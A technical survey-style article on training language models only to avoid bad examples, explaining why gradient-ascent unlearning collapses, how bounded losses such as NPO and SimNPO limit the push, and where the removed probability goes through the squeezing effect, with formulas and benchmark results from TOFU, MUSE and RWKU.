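# Training models only to avoid bad examples: collapse, gibberish and new harms in unlearning, reinforcement learning and contrastive training

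## What it means to train a model only to avoid something

An avoidance objective is a training objective that rewards a machine-learning model only for moving away from given examples. The examples might be passages of text that a company must remove from a language model, solutions that a checking program has marked as wrong, or unrelated pictures that the model should represent differently. Most training instead gives a model examples of good output and makes it more likely to produce output like them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, call any training that lowers the likelihood of selected outputs "negative learning". They find it in machine unlearning, training on human preferences, reinforcement learning and text generation that discourages repeats of earlier responses. Related methods go back to work on classifiers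 trained on items whose only label might be a category they do not belong to.

Cost and privacy law both give developers reasons to train this way. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) point out in *Large Language Model Unlearning* that user reports and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) supply harmful outputs at little cost, whereas good answers often require paid human writers. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) cite European and Californian rules under which people can ask for the deletion of information used in training.

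Training a model only to avoid something can cause collapse, a rapid loss of general ability during training that often ends in repeated or meaningless output. Developers therefore usually add an anchor, which is any part of training that specifies what the model should stay near or move towards while it avoids something.

### Models, probabilities and training steps

A language model is, mathematically, a probability distribution over outputs. It builds text from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

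p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Because the sum is always one, a model cannot make one output less likely without making at least one other output more likely.

The standard formula for the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Such products shrink quickly as tokens are added. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a billion observations have a probability of about one half each, and their product is far below machine precision. Researchers therefore work with the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum. The usual training loss is the negative log-likelihood, −log p(y) for an example y, averaged over the data.

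Training lowers this loss in small steps. The gradient is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises the loss fastest, and each gradient step moves the parameters a short distance the opposite way. Gradient ascent moves them along the gradient instead, which raises the loss on the chosen examples.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for what it does, has its own vocabulary for these objects. A policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs or actions. A reference model is a frozen copy of the model, usually from before training, against which developers measure change. They often measure it with the KL divergence, which for two distributions P and Q is

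D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The order of P and Q matters because each term in the divergence is weighted by P(x). If P is the original model and Q is the new one, the divergence becomes large when the new model has nearly stopped producing something the original produced. Yao and colleagues chose this order for their unlearning method so that the new model would still cover everything the original covered.

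Training data is on-policy if the current model produced it, and off-policy if it comes from an older or different model. Lambert notes that the term "on-policy" is used more loosely in preference training, where it can also include outputs from the model as it was at the start of the current training stage.

### The missing floor

Training a model to lower log p, where p is the probability it gives an answer, can improve the loss without limit, whereas training it to raise log p can go no further than zero, at p = 1. In natural logarithms, log p is about −0.7 when p is one half, −4.6 at one in a hundred, −13.8 at one in a million and −27.6 at one in a trillion. Each tenfold cut in p improves the loss by about 2.3, even though no user could notice the difference after the first few cuts.

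The imbalance also appears in the individual training steps. The slope of log p with respect to the answer's logit is 1 − p, so each step moves the logit in proportion to 1 − p. Steps that raise log p therefore shrink towards zero as p approaches one, while steps that lower it grow as p approaches zero.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, prove a general version of this for examples that are used repeatedly in training. With small enough steps, successive updates on a positive example never get stronger, while those on a negative example never get weaker. When a model chooses among separate outputs, the push on the negative example's logit levels off at one. For a Gaussian policy, which picks a continuous quantity such as a steering angle, the push grows without bound. The proof keeps the example's weight constant and lets the output scores move freely,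 but in a real network the same parameters determine all the scores. The result therefore describes the push on the outputs, but not how a whole network responds to it.

The same analysis covers training on positive and negative examples together. If the positive examples carry more total weight, the policy can settle at a stable point, farther from the negative examples than where the positive examples alone would have put it. If the weights are equal, the policy generally drifts without settling. If the negative examples carry more weight, no stable finite resting point exists. Training only to avoid something falls into this last case because it gives no weight to positive examples.

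Researchers noticed the missing lower bound on the loss well before the current interest in unlearning. *Detecting and Exorcising Statistical Demons from Language Models* (2020), which trained language models against negative text, warned that carelessly subtracting one log-likelihood from another gives a degenerate, unbounded loss that training cannot optimise.

Training a model only to avoid an output also leaves the target undefined. Raising p(y) to one fixes the whole distribution, since every other output must then have probability zero, but lowering p(y) to zero fixes only the probability of y. The loss is the same whether the freed probability goes to a better answer, a worse one or a row of commas. Wang and colleagues note that the basic objective is unbounded below and "specifies no learning target". Yao and colleagues write that without examples of helpful answers "we do not know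 which direction to go", so they count blank space or nonsense in reply to a harmful prompt as a success. This is reasonable given that their priority is to stop the harm, but a developer who also wants useful replies needs more than bad examples.

### The same form in three settings

Machine unlearning shows the structure most plainly. Its purpose is to remove the influence of a forget set, while behaviour on a second body of data, the retain set, stays the same. The ideal result would be the model that training from scratch on the retain set alone would have produced, but such retraining usually costs too much. Gradient ascent (GA) is the common shortcut. It minimises

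L_GA = the average of log p(y | x) over the forget set,

where x is a prompt and y the text to forget. This is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, so it has no lower bound, and Zhang and colleagues trace the collapse of GA-trained models into gibberish to that fact.

In reinforcement learning, a negative reward takes the place of the forget set. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, study mathematics problems where a program checks each answer and gives a reward of +1 or −1. They split the objective into one part that raises the probability of correct answers and another that lowers the probability of incorrect ones. The negative part uses p, the probability of an incorrect answer, where unlearning uses log p. Because the model trains on fresh samples of its own output, an answer with probability p is penalized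 only a fraction p of the time. The average push on its logit is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which shrinks toward zero as the answer becomes rarer.

That protection depends on drawing fresh samples from the current model. When training uses a fixed set of old outputs, it keeps penalising the same answer however rare that answer has become under the current model, and the objective again includes log p. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) analyses this case with the same two rewards. Driving the probability of just one penalised output to zero makes the objective arbitrarily large. The logits go towards minus infinity and, without safeguards, the model's behaviour eventually degenerates.

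An older alternative, unlikelihood training, minimises −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the unwanted output. The gradient on that output's logit has size p, so it also fades as the output becomes rare. But the loss goes to infinity as p approaches one. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains a model to move away from another model's flawed reasoning, rejects the unlikelihood loss for this reason, citing loss explosions and unstable training on tokens that the model predicts with near certainty, such as punctuation. The gradient on the logit never exceeds one, but it is largest on these tokens, many of which are basic parts of the language.

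The size of the downward push on a penalised output's logit, for a single choice, differs sharply between the three versions:

| Quantity that training lowers | p = 0.99 | p = 0.50 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log p (gradient ascent; off-policy negative reward) | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| p (on-policy negative reward) | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| −log(1 − p) (unlikelihood training) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

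Contrastive training deals with representations instead of answers. An encoder f turns each input, such as an image, into a vector, and training should place similar inputs close together and unrelated ones apart. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, analyse a widely used loss of this kind. It takes two altered versions x and y of one item, for example two crops of the same photograph, together with a number of other items x_i drawn at random, and computes

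−log [ exp(f(x)·f(y)/τ) / ( exp(f(x)·f(y)/τ) + Σ_i exp(f(x_i)·f(y)/τ) ) ]

where τ is a constant. The numerator pulls the matching pair together, and the sum over random items pushes everything else away. Without the matching pair, only the push would remain, and vectors in unlimited space can always move further apart, just as log p can always fall further. The loss that Wang and Isola study does not allow this. It keeps every vector at length one, on the surface of a sphere where no two points can be more than two units apart. They give a further reason for the restriction: without it, an encoder could make the softmax as sharp as it liked by stretching all the vectors.

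### Three questions about any avoidance objective

When training lowers log p for bad examples, nothing in the loss stops log p from falling further. Limiting the decrease requires a loss of a different shape, an early end to training, or an anchor, such as a term that keeps the policy close to a reference model. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024) concludes that such a term is necessary to lower the likelihood of rejected data stably.

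When training makes an output less likely, other outputs must become more likely, but the loss does not specify which ones. That depends on the probabilities the model had before the update and on how the update spreads across the other outputs. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) followed a range of responses through preference training, found that none of them had become more likely, and asked, "Where has the probability mass gone?" Researchers have not settled how to describe the overall effect. According to Wang and colleagues, existing work treats negative examples variously as a means of forgetting, as a restraint on the rest of training, and as an indirect way of steering a model towards an unstated target.

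Training a model to avoid one answer can also change its other answers, because the parameters that produce an unwanted sentence also produce ordinary ones. Ren and Sutherland express the change in a model's predictions on one input, after a training step on another, as a product of three factors: the current predictions on the first input, the direction in which the loss pushes the predictions on the second, and a measure of how similar the two inputs are to the network. In their experiment with handwritten digits, the network treated images of 4 and 9 as similar, so training on either digit also raised its probability on images of the other. A training step that lowers a digit's probability on one image likewise lowers it on similar images. When Yao and colleagues applied gradient ascent to harmful answers for about a thousand batches, the model produced nonsense in reply to harmless factual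 questions as well.

A model with only four possible answers to one prompt is small enough to follow by hand:

| Answer | Quality | Probability before training |
|---|---|---|
| A | unwanted | 0.50 |
| B | good | 0.30 |
| C | mediocre | 0.19 |
| D | gibberish | 0.01 |

An avoidance objective for this model penalizes only A. It does not distinguish B from D, although almost any user would. If each of the four logits can change freely, the example can show how strongly training pushes A down and which answers gain probability as a result. It has only one prompt, so it cannot show damage to the model's behaviour on other prompts.

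## Gradient ascent unlearning and losses that level off

Gradient ascent (GA) entered language-model unlearning as a low-compute way to honour deletion requests. Cleaning the training text or adding formal privacy guarantees would require retraining the model after each request. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) instead negated the ordinary training loss on the text to be forgotten and trained for a few more steps. They estimated that retraining their largest model would take about 3.5 million times as much computation.

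The experiments used GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and 200-token passages that an earlier challenge had identified as fairly easy to extract. Training stopped once the model reproduced the passages no better than text it had never seen. On one measure, the share of next tokens predicted correctly, the largest model fell from 93.4% to 31.0%, while its average accuracy on nine general benchmarks barely moved, from 52.3% to 51.9%. The smallest model's benchmark average fell further, from 43.4% to 39.9%, and its score on dialogue tasks fell from 9.4 to 2.6.

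The damage also depended on how much text the model had to forget at once. Forgetting up to 32 passages did little harm to average benchmark accuracy, but forgetting 128 lowered it substantially in models of every size. When Jang and colleagues split the 128 passages into four groups and removed one group after another, accuracy hardly fell. The type of text mattered too. Ten rounds of unlearning on patent backgrounds lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's benchmark accuracy by 4.5 points, while the same amount of training on corporate emails lowered it by 0.4.

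Yao and colleagues gave three reasons for choosing gradient ascent. It lowers the probability of harmful tokens directly, whereas training on human preferences does so indirectly, over many rounds. It takes about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning. They also argued that large language models have enough capacity to tolerate an operation that would be too disruptive in a small classifier. The GPT-Neo results give the third argument some support, but only for training that stops at a modest threshold.

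When Yao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, the loss on the harmful answers had risen above 60 after about 200 batches, yet the model still gave harmful replies. This is probably because the loss covers only the answers in the forget set, so a model can make those answers extremely improbable and still give other harmful ones. Yao and colleagues therefore kept training for three to five times as many batches after the loss had shot up. During this extra training, it matters how strongly the loss keeps pushing down the probability of text that the model has already forgotten.

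### Why the push does not fade

The log-probability of a label y is its logit minus a term that all the logits share:

log p_y = z_y − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The derivative of log p_y is 1 − p_y with respect to the label's own logit z_y, and −p_j with respect to any other logit z_j. Gradient ascent lowers log p_y, so a step of size η lowers z_y by η(1 − p_y), which is almost the full η when p_y is close to 0.

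If a label already has a probability of one in a million and the step size is 0.01, a thousand more steps still lower its logit by about ten and its probability by a factor of more than 20,000.

In a real model, training changes logits only by changing weights. Zhang and colleagues show the effect in a linear classifier, where each logit is the dot product of a weight vector and the input x. The gradient for the label's weight vector is (1 − p_y)x, which is almost exactly x once the model has forgotten the label. Each further step therefore subtracts nearly the same vector, and the weights drift at a nearly constant speed. Other inputs that point in a similar direction to x also lose probability for that label, even if unlearning was not meant to affect them.

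*Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to networks with many layers. It proves that if gradient ascent drives the loss to infinity, the logits also grow without limit. If the signals entering the final layer stay bounded, that layer's weights must then grow without limit too; otherwise, the gradients become arbitrarily large at some steps. These results apply to endless training, and the researchers acknowledge that the growth may not disrupt a finite run immediately. In their experiments, though, weights grew excessively even when each step also included ordinary training on retained data.

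### What collapse looks like

The most extreme figures come from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022), which used gradient ascent only as a baseline. The paper applied it to GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, with toxic online comments as the forget set, and then measured perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a value of 16 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. Gradient ascent raised the model's perplexity from 16.4 to above 10 billion.

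GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a model that guessed uniformly at random would have a perplexity of about 50,000. The damaged model did far worse than that because it gave almost no probability to the tokens that came next. Its share of toxic outputs had meanwhile fallen from 4.8% to zero, so it would have counted as a complete success if judged only on forgetting.

In the same paper, Ilharco and colleagues tested whether large models can tolerate gradient ascent. They used it to make three sizes of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, forget eight image-classification tasks, then measured accuracy on ImageNet, which has a thousand categories. One of the smaller versions fell from 63.4% to 0.25%, close to the 0.1% expected from random guessing. Greater size helped, but the largest version still lost more than three-quarters of its accuracy, falling from 75.5% to 16.3%.

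TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, allows a more exact test. It contains 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers written by GPT-4. Because the authors do not exist, a model can learn about them only from this dataset. Researchers can so train one model on all the authors and another only on those to be retained, then use the second as the standard for how the first should behave after unlearning.

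Zhang and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat on all 200 authors and then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. They measured forget quality as the p-value from a statistical test of whether the unlearned and retrained models behave alike on the forget set. They took values above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting. A separate utility score measured general ability and real-world knowledge.

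When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth training step and then deteriorated sharply. With 5% and 10%, forget quality never reached 0.05, and after peaking it shrank to exponentially small values. Utility quickly dropped to zero, the KL divergence from the original model grew explosively and the output turned into gibberish. Forget quality fell too because a model that had never seen the authors would answer in fluent but incorrect sentences, not gibberish.

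Stopping early can prevent the worst of this, as it did for Jang and colleagues. But the best time to stop varied from task to task, and Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that predicted it. For the two larger forget sets, the model would have failed their test no matter when training stopped.

Gradient ascent does not make every model trained on TOFU collapse. Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, ran it on Llama-2-7B with 1% of the authors to forget, and utility fell only from 0.624 to 0.599. But forget quality was just 0.007, so the model had not forgotten enough to pass the test.

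### Unlikelihood training and negative preference optimization

One remedy is to choose a loss that levels off as the unwanted output becomes rare. Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019 to discourage repetitive text, uses the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives an unwanted token. This loss reaches its minimum of zero at p = 0, and its gradient with respect to that token's logit shrinks in proportion to p.

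The unlikelihood loss works poorly, however, when p is the probability of a whole answer. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, the full answer has a probability of only about 0.005. The loss would then barely change the model, even though the model would produce most of the text when prompted. The loss is therefore better suited to single tokens.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed, avoids the problem with whole answers by measuring the probability of the text against a reference model. They took the loss used in direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and removed the preferred answer. Let r be the probability of the unwanted text under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model. Then

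L_NPO = (2/β) × the average of log(1 + r^β) over the forget set

where β is a positive constant. As r approaches zero, the logarithm approaches zero as well, so the loss has a floor.

Gradient ascent is the limiting case as β goes to zero. For small β, r^β is approximately 1 + β log r, so log(1 + r^β) is approximately log 2 + (β/2) log r. Multiplying by 2/β gives a constant plus log r. Since the reference model is frozen, lowering log r is the same as lowering log p.

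The gradient of the NPO loss is the gradient of log p multiplied by a weight:

W = 2r^β / (r^β + 1)

At the start of training r is one and W is also one, however probable or improbable the text was to begin with. The weight then falls as the text becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. The constant β determines how soon this happens:

| r (current probability ÷ reference probability) | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.01 | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 |
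|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.00002 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |

At β = 0.1, the weight is still about three-quarters when the text has become a hundred times less likely, and it falls to 0.02 only at r = 10⁻²⁰. Because r compares whole answers, a 50-token answer reaches that value when its average token has become about two and a half times less likely. For a one-word answer, training at the same setting would behave almost like gradient ascent until long after the word had vanished from the model's output.

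Zhang and colleagues also prove that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point faster than NPO does in logistic regression, a model with two possible labels and a single weight vector. They assume that the forget set has no more examples than the inputs have dimensions, and that the inputs are nearly at right angles to each other and neither too long nor too short. The distance from the starting weights after t steps then grows in proportion to t for gradient ascent and to the logarithm of t for NPO. Late in training, ten times as many steps move the weights ten times as far under gradient ascent, but add only a roughly constant distance under NPO.

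In the theorem, drift under NPO grows logarithmically, so it slows but never stops. The theorem measures that drift by how much the logits change on the forget examples. Its setting includes no retained data, and its inputs are nearly at right angles, so they hardly affect one another. The proof therefore explains why NPO pushes less on text the model has already forgotten, but not how much this push harms everything else.

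On TOFU, NPO performed much better than gradient ascent. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, NPO achieved nearly perfect forget quality and utility remained competitive. At 5%, only versions of NPO achieved forget quality above 0.05. At 10%, only NPO with additional training on retained authors did so while preserving most of the model's utility. NPO's forget quality also levelled off after several epochs instead of falling sharply, so it mattered less when training stopped.

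Those comparisons of forgetting against utility use the epoch at which each method had its highest forget quality. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, instead scored methods at the end of training. On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, NPO had a forget quality of 0.007 and gradient ascent 0.014, with almost identical utility. By the test that Zhang and colleagues used, neither method had made the model forget TOFU's fictitious authors. The advantage of NPO on TOFU therefore depends on the settings and on when forgetting is measured, even though its gradient does fade as the mathematics predicts.

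### Later ways of limiting the push

SimNPO, a variant of NPO, needs no reference model. According to *GRACE* (2026), it replaces the reference with a constant, which experimenters commonly set to zero. *BalDRO* (2026) gives the resulting loss, which divides the log-probability of an answer by its length. If q is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, the loss is

L_SimNPO = (2/β) × the average of log(1 + q^β)

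and the corresponding weight is 2q^β / (1 + q^β). At β = 3.5, the setting that *GRACE* uses, the weight is 0.82 when q is 0.9, 0.16 when q is 0.5 and 0.0006 when q is 0.1. Text that the model already found improbable receives little push from the start, so training concentrates on passages that the model can reproduce well. Dividing by length also means that long and short answers with the same average token probability receive the same weight.

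A saturated version of gradient ascent goes further, because its lowest point lies at a probability above zero. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, use the loss

p^β log p

for each token. Its slope with respect to log p is p^β(1 + β log p), which is zero at p = e^(−1/β). Above that probability, training makes the token less likely. Below it, the direction reverses and training makes the token slightly more likely. The constant β thus sets a target, which is about 0.007 at β = 0.2 and about 0.00005 at β = 0.1. Gradient ascent, unlikelihood training and NPO all lack such a resting point, since each of their losses keeps improving until the probability is exactly zero.

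Pang and colleagues leave the loss on the forget set with no lower bound, but change the direction of each update. They borrow from label smoothing, a technique that spreads part of a training label over several alternatives. They pair each passage to forget with several ordinary examples, such as similar questions about authors the model should remember, and combine the losses in proportions set by a smoothing rate.

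The effect of smoothing varied by model. With 1% of TOFU to forget, the best smoothing rate raised forget quality from 0.05 to 0.40 on OPT-2.7B and from 0.05 to 0.10 on Phi-1.5B, a small Microsoft model. On Llama-2-7B, forget quality did not rise above 0.007. Smoothing may matter more when the forget set is harder. Citing the same work, the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that plain gradient ascent on OPT-2.7B led to a perplexity of around 10⁷¹ when the text to forget was *Harry Potter*.

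Garg and colleagues limit the weights instead of the loss. They use low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small added matrix, and pass every entry of that matrix through a sine or tanh function. This keeps each entry between -1 and 1, however long training continues. They apply the function only to the added weights, because applying it to the original weights would overwrite what the model had learned.

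Tests on models with 125 million to 8 billion parameters reportedly showed better forgetting with retained knowledge intact. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that the method also remains stable at 70 billion parameters, where the usual combination of gradient ascent, retained data and low-rank adaptation diverges. The limit prevents endless growth, but an entry of one is still large compared with the typical weights of a language model, so a model could suffer serious damage well before reaching it.

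A model can also unlearn without training on a reversed loss. After measuring the collapse of GPT-2 Large, Ilharco and colleagues trained a copy of the original model to produce toxic text, calculated how its weights had changed, and subtracted that change from the original weights. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. The training used an ordinary loss, which cannot fall below zero, and the reversal was a single subtraction whose size the researchers could choose after testing the result.

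Huang and colleagues developed this approach by training the copy to memorise the forget set while keeping its predictions on retained data close to the original's. They then moved the weights in the opposite direction by a factor α:

θ_forget = θ_original + α(θ_original − θ_memorised)

On MUSE, a benchmark for removing news articles or books, setting α to 4 reduced the score for knowledge of the forget set from 63.9 to 1.6 and the score for retained knowledge only from 55.2 to 54.9. At α = 8, the score for retained knowledge fell to 49.5. Setting α too high still does harm, but the decline was gradual enough for a developer to notice and correct.

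### How the losses compare in 2026

The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that comparisons of unlearning methods are sensitive to how thoroughly each one is tuned. Yüce and colleagues addressed this by automatically searching over the settings of every method. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TOFU, with 10% of the authors to be forgotten, and Phi-3-Mini on RWKU, a benchmark of facts about real public figures.

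A language model judged the answers, including answers to reworded questions. A method's main score is the percentage drop in the forget-set score minus the percentage drop in the retain-set score, with negative results counted as zero.

| Method | What happens to the push | TOFU | RWKU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference (gradient ascent plus retained data) | does not fade | 22.4 | 45.2 |
| NPO | fades relative to the reference model | 43.0 | 8.5 |
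| SimNPO | fades as the average token probability falls | 62.8 | 22.1 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | fades token by token | 62.1 | 51.9 |
| JensUn | fades as the output approaches a set refusal | 88.3 | 49.3 |
| ATWU | fades token by token, with learned weights for which tokens to forget | 91.7 | 58.7 |

Gradient difference did worse than every loss that levels off on TOFU, but it scored far above both NPO and SimNPO on RWKU. There it removed 81.9% of the forget-set score, compared with 47.6% for NPO, and did slightly less damage to retained knowledge. A loss that levels off can evidently stop unlearning too soon when the model learned the facts in its original training, although the two benchmarks also used different models.

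JensUn has a high TOFU score but fails in a different way, because the model loses much of its ability to write. Its loss uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that never exceeds log 2. The model forgot the authors it was meant to forget and kept most of the facts it was meant to retain. But judges preferred its output to the original model's in only 11% of comparisons, and its score for varied wording fell from 546 to 236. A bounded loss and a good unlearning score therefore do not rule out the kind of damage that researchers call collapse.

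The clearest evidence that levelling off helps comes from a smaller experiment in the same paper that changed only the loss. Yüce and colleagues gave a model with 1 billion parameters perfect labels marking which tokens in each answer carried the information to forget. Gradient ascent on just those tokens scored 39.5. The saturated loss, which levels off, scored 86.2 on the same tokens, removing nearly twice as much of the unwanted knowledge with half the damage to the rest. Even without labels, weighted gradient ascent scored 41.5.

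These are single runs judged by a language model, but a difference of almost 47 points is hard to attribute to noise. The experiment also separates the choice of tokens from the shape of the loss, two problems that others often mix together. Choosing the right tokens did not make up for a loss that never levels off, and a loss that does level off performed far better when it applied only to those tokens.

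### What a bounded loss leaves unsolved

A lower bound on the loss does not limit the damage to the model. On MUSE, Huang and colleagues found that gradient ascent and NPO each reduced the score for retained knowledge from 55.2 to zero. NPO's updates start at full strength and weaken only after the forget set has become much less likely, so a model can lose its other abilities in the meantime.

In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) found a similar drop in utility on TOFU. When they used NPO to make a model forget 5% of TOFU's fictitious authors, its utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11. They then had GPT-4 pick out the words that carried unwanted information and applied NPO only to those. Utility still fell by 74%, and the model also got worse at predicting the ordinary words in the same answers, although the loss function did not penalise them.

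Making one wording unlikely can also leave the underlying fact in place. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget 25 facts about the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, using only direct questions. After NPO, direct questions still drew out 16% of the facts. Adding indirect questions and reversed ones, which give the fact and ask for the event, to the test raised this to 96%. Training on reversed questions as well, and on a more varied set of retained facts, cut the 96% to 12%. The loss function was the same, so the improvement came from the data.

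The same models also forgot too much. NPO training on direct questions cut the share of correct answers about the space shuttle itself, apart from the disaster, from 44% to 16%. When asked which letter in the word "Challenger" is the first to repeat, the original model correctly answered L, but the NPO-trained model answered C. The training examples had penalised answers about *Challenger* without showing which related knowledge to keep. Some of this difficulty may be unavoidable when a method uses only the forget set. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) derives a lower bound on the difficulty of unlearning, which rises as the ideal retrained model depends more on the retained data.

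A bounded loss also does not determine what the model will produce in place of the forgotten answers. Peleg and colleagues had the Llama model forget four topics in succession and measured how often it answered questions about them with gibberish. The share was 0.4% for the original model, 84.1% after gradient difference and 25.3% after NPO. It was 77.2% after JensUn, even though JensUn has a bounded loss and trains the model to give a refusal. The model often began the refusal and then continued with irrelevant text.

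NPO reduced the problem considerably, but a quarter of the model's answers still made no sense. Zhou and colleagues traced part of the distortion to the softmax. Training can make a token less likely by lowering its logit or by raising the logits of other tokens, and the NPO loss does not distinguish between the two. They replaced the token's probability in the loss with its logit, so that raising the other logits no longer lowers the loss. Combined with ordinary training on the harmless words in each answer, this changed the model's predictions less than NPO did, on both the forget set and the retain set.

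## Where the removed probability goes

A gradient step that lowers log p(y) reduces the logit of the penalised output y and raises the logit of every other output. By the derivatives given earlier for gradient ascent, a step of size η has two effects:

- z_y falls by η(1 − p_y)
- z_v rises by ηp_v, for every other output v

The increases in the other outputs' logits add up to exactly the decrease in the penalized output's logit, because the other probabilities sum to 1 − p_y. Each increase is proportional to the output's probability, so an output with a probability of 0.30 gets thirty times the increase of one with a probability of 0.01. For any two unpenalized outputs i and j, the step multiplies the ratio p_i / p_j by exp(η(p_i − p_j)), which always raises the more likely output's probability relative to the other's.

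### The four answers, worked through

In the earlier four-answer example, with a step size of 1 and each logit free to move, penalising A and penalising D have very different results:

| Answer | Start | Penalise A, 1 step | Penalise A, 5 steps | Penalise D, 1 step | Penalise D, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (unwanted) | 0.50 | 0.320 | 0.002 | 0.564 | 0.913 |
| B (good) | 0.30 | 0.427 | 0.892 | 0.277 | 0.063 |
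| C (mediocre) | 0.19 | 0.242 | 0.104 | 0.157 | 0.024 |
| D (gibberish) | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.000005 |

One step against A has roughly the effect a developer would want. A's probability falls by 0.18, with about 70% of that going to B and nearly all the rest to C. B gains the most only because it was already the most likely alternative. If B and D had started with each other's probabilities, D, the gibberish, would have gained as much as B did.

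One training step against D lowers its probability by less than 0.01, because D was already very unlikely, but raises A's by 0.064, more than eight times as much. The rest of A's gain comes from B and C, which are both better answers than A. Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect: when training pushes an unlikely output down further, probability concentrates on the output that was already most likely.

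A simple threshold separates the two cases. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, show that when a small step penalises an output s, another output i gains only if

p_s + p_i > C, where C = Σ_j p_j²

C is the probability that two independent samples from the model match, and it starts at 0.376 in the example. When A is the target, p_s alone is 0.50, which is already above C, so every other answer clears the threshold, whereas only A clears it when D is the target.

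The threshold also explains the five-step results. As A becomes less likely, more of the other answers fall below the threshold. D starts to lose probability at the second step and C at the third, and B ends up with nearly all of it. Penalising a likely answer for long enough makes it unlikely, and penalising it further then causes the same squeezing as penalising an answer that was unlikely from the start.

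Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, prove a related result for a single step of any size. A stronger penalty leaves the remaining probability less evenly spread across the other outputs, unless those outputs were equally likely to begin with.

Some analyses leave out the rise in the other logits. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) assumes that unlearning lowers only the target's logit, which would keep the other outputs in the same proportions. Removing A completely would then leave B at 0.60, C at 0.38 and D at 0.02. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, try to derive squeezing from the same single-logit change, but their proof contains a sign error. Lowering D's logit alone would raise the probabilities of A, B and C by the same factor. Squeezing requires each of the other logits to rise by ηp_v as well.

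### Squeezing in preference training

Ren and Sutherland derived the effect for a classifier that computes logits from fixed features. They proved that penalising a class always lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other class. Whether the remaining classes gain or lose probability depends on the starting distribution.

They illustrated this with 50 classes and a step size of 0.5. When every class had a probability of about 0.02, the probability removed from the penalised class was spread evenly over the others. When a handful of classes dominated, penalising the top class raised the other likely ones and left the rest almost unchanged. The same penalty on a class with a probability of about 0.00001 sharply raised the top class and lowered all the others, including several that had been fairly likely. The pattern was even clearer with 1,000 classes.

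In this classifier, the effective step is the learning rate multiplied by the squared length of the feature vector, so a small learning rate can still produce a large change in the logits. The step size of 0.5 therefore can't be compared directly with the smaller learning rates that developers use for language models.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces this redistribution in a simple classifier. It argues that penalties on rejected answers are not harmful in themselves and need weakening only once an answer is very unlikely. Similarly, Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, blames squeezing on "improperly applied gradient ascent".

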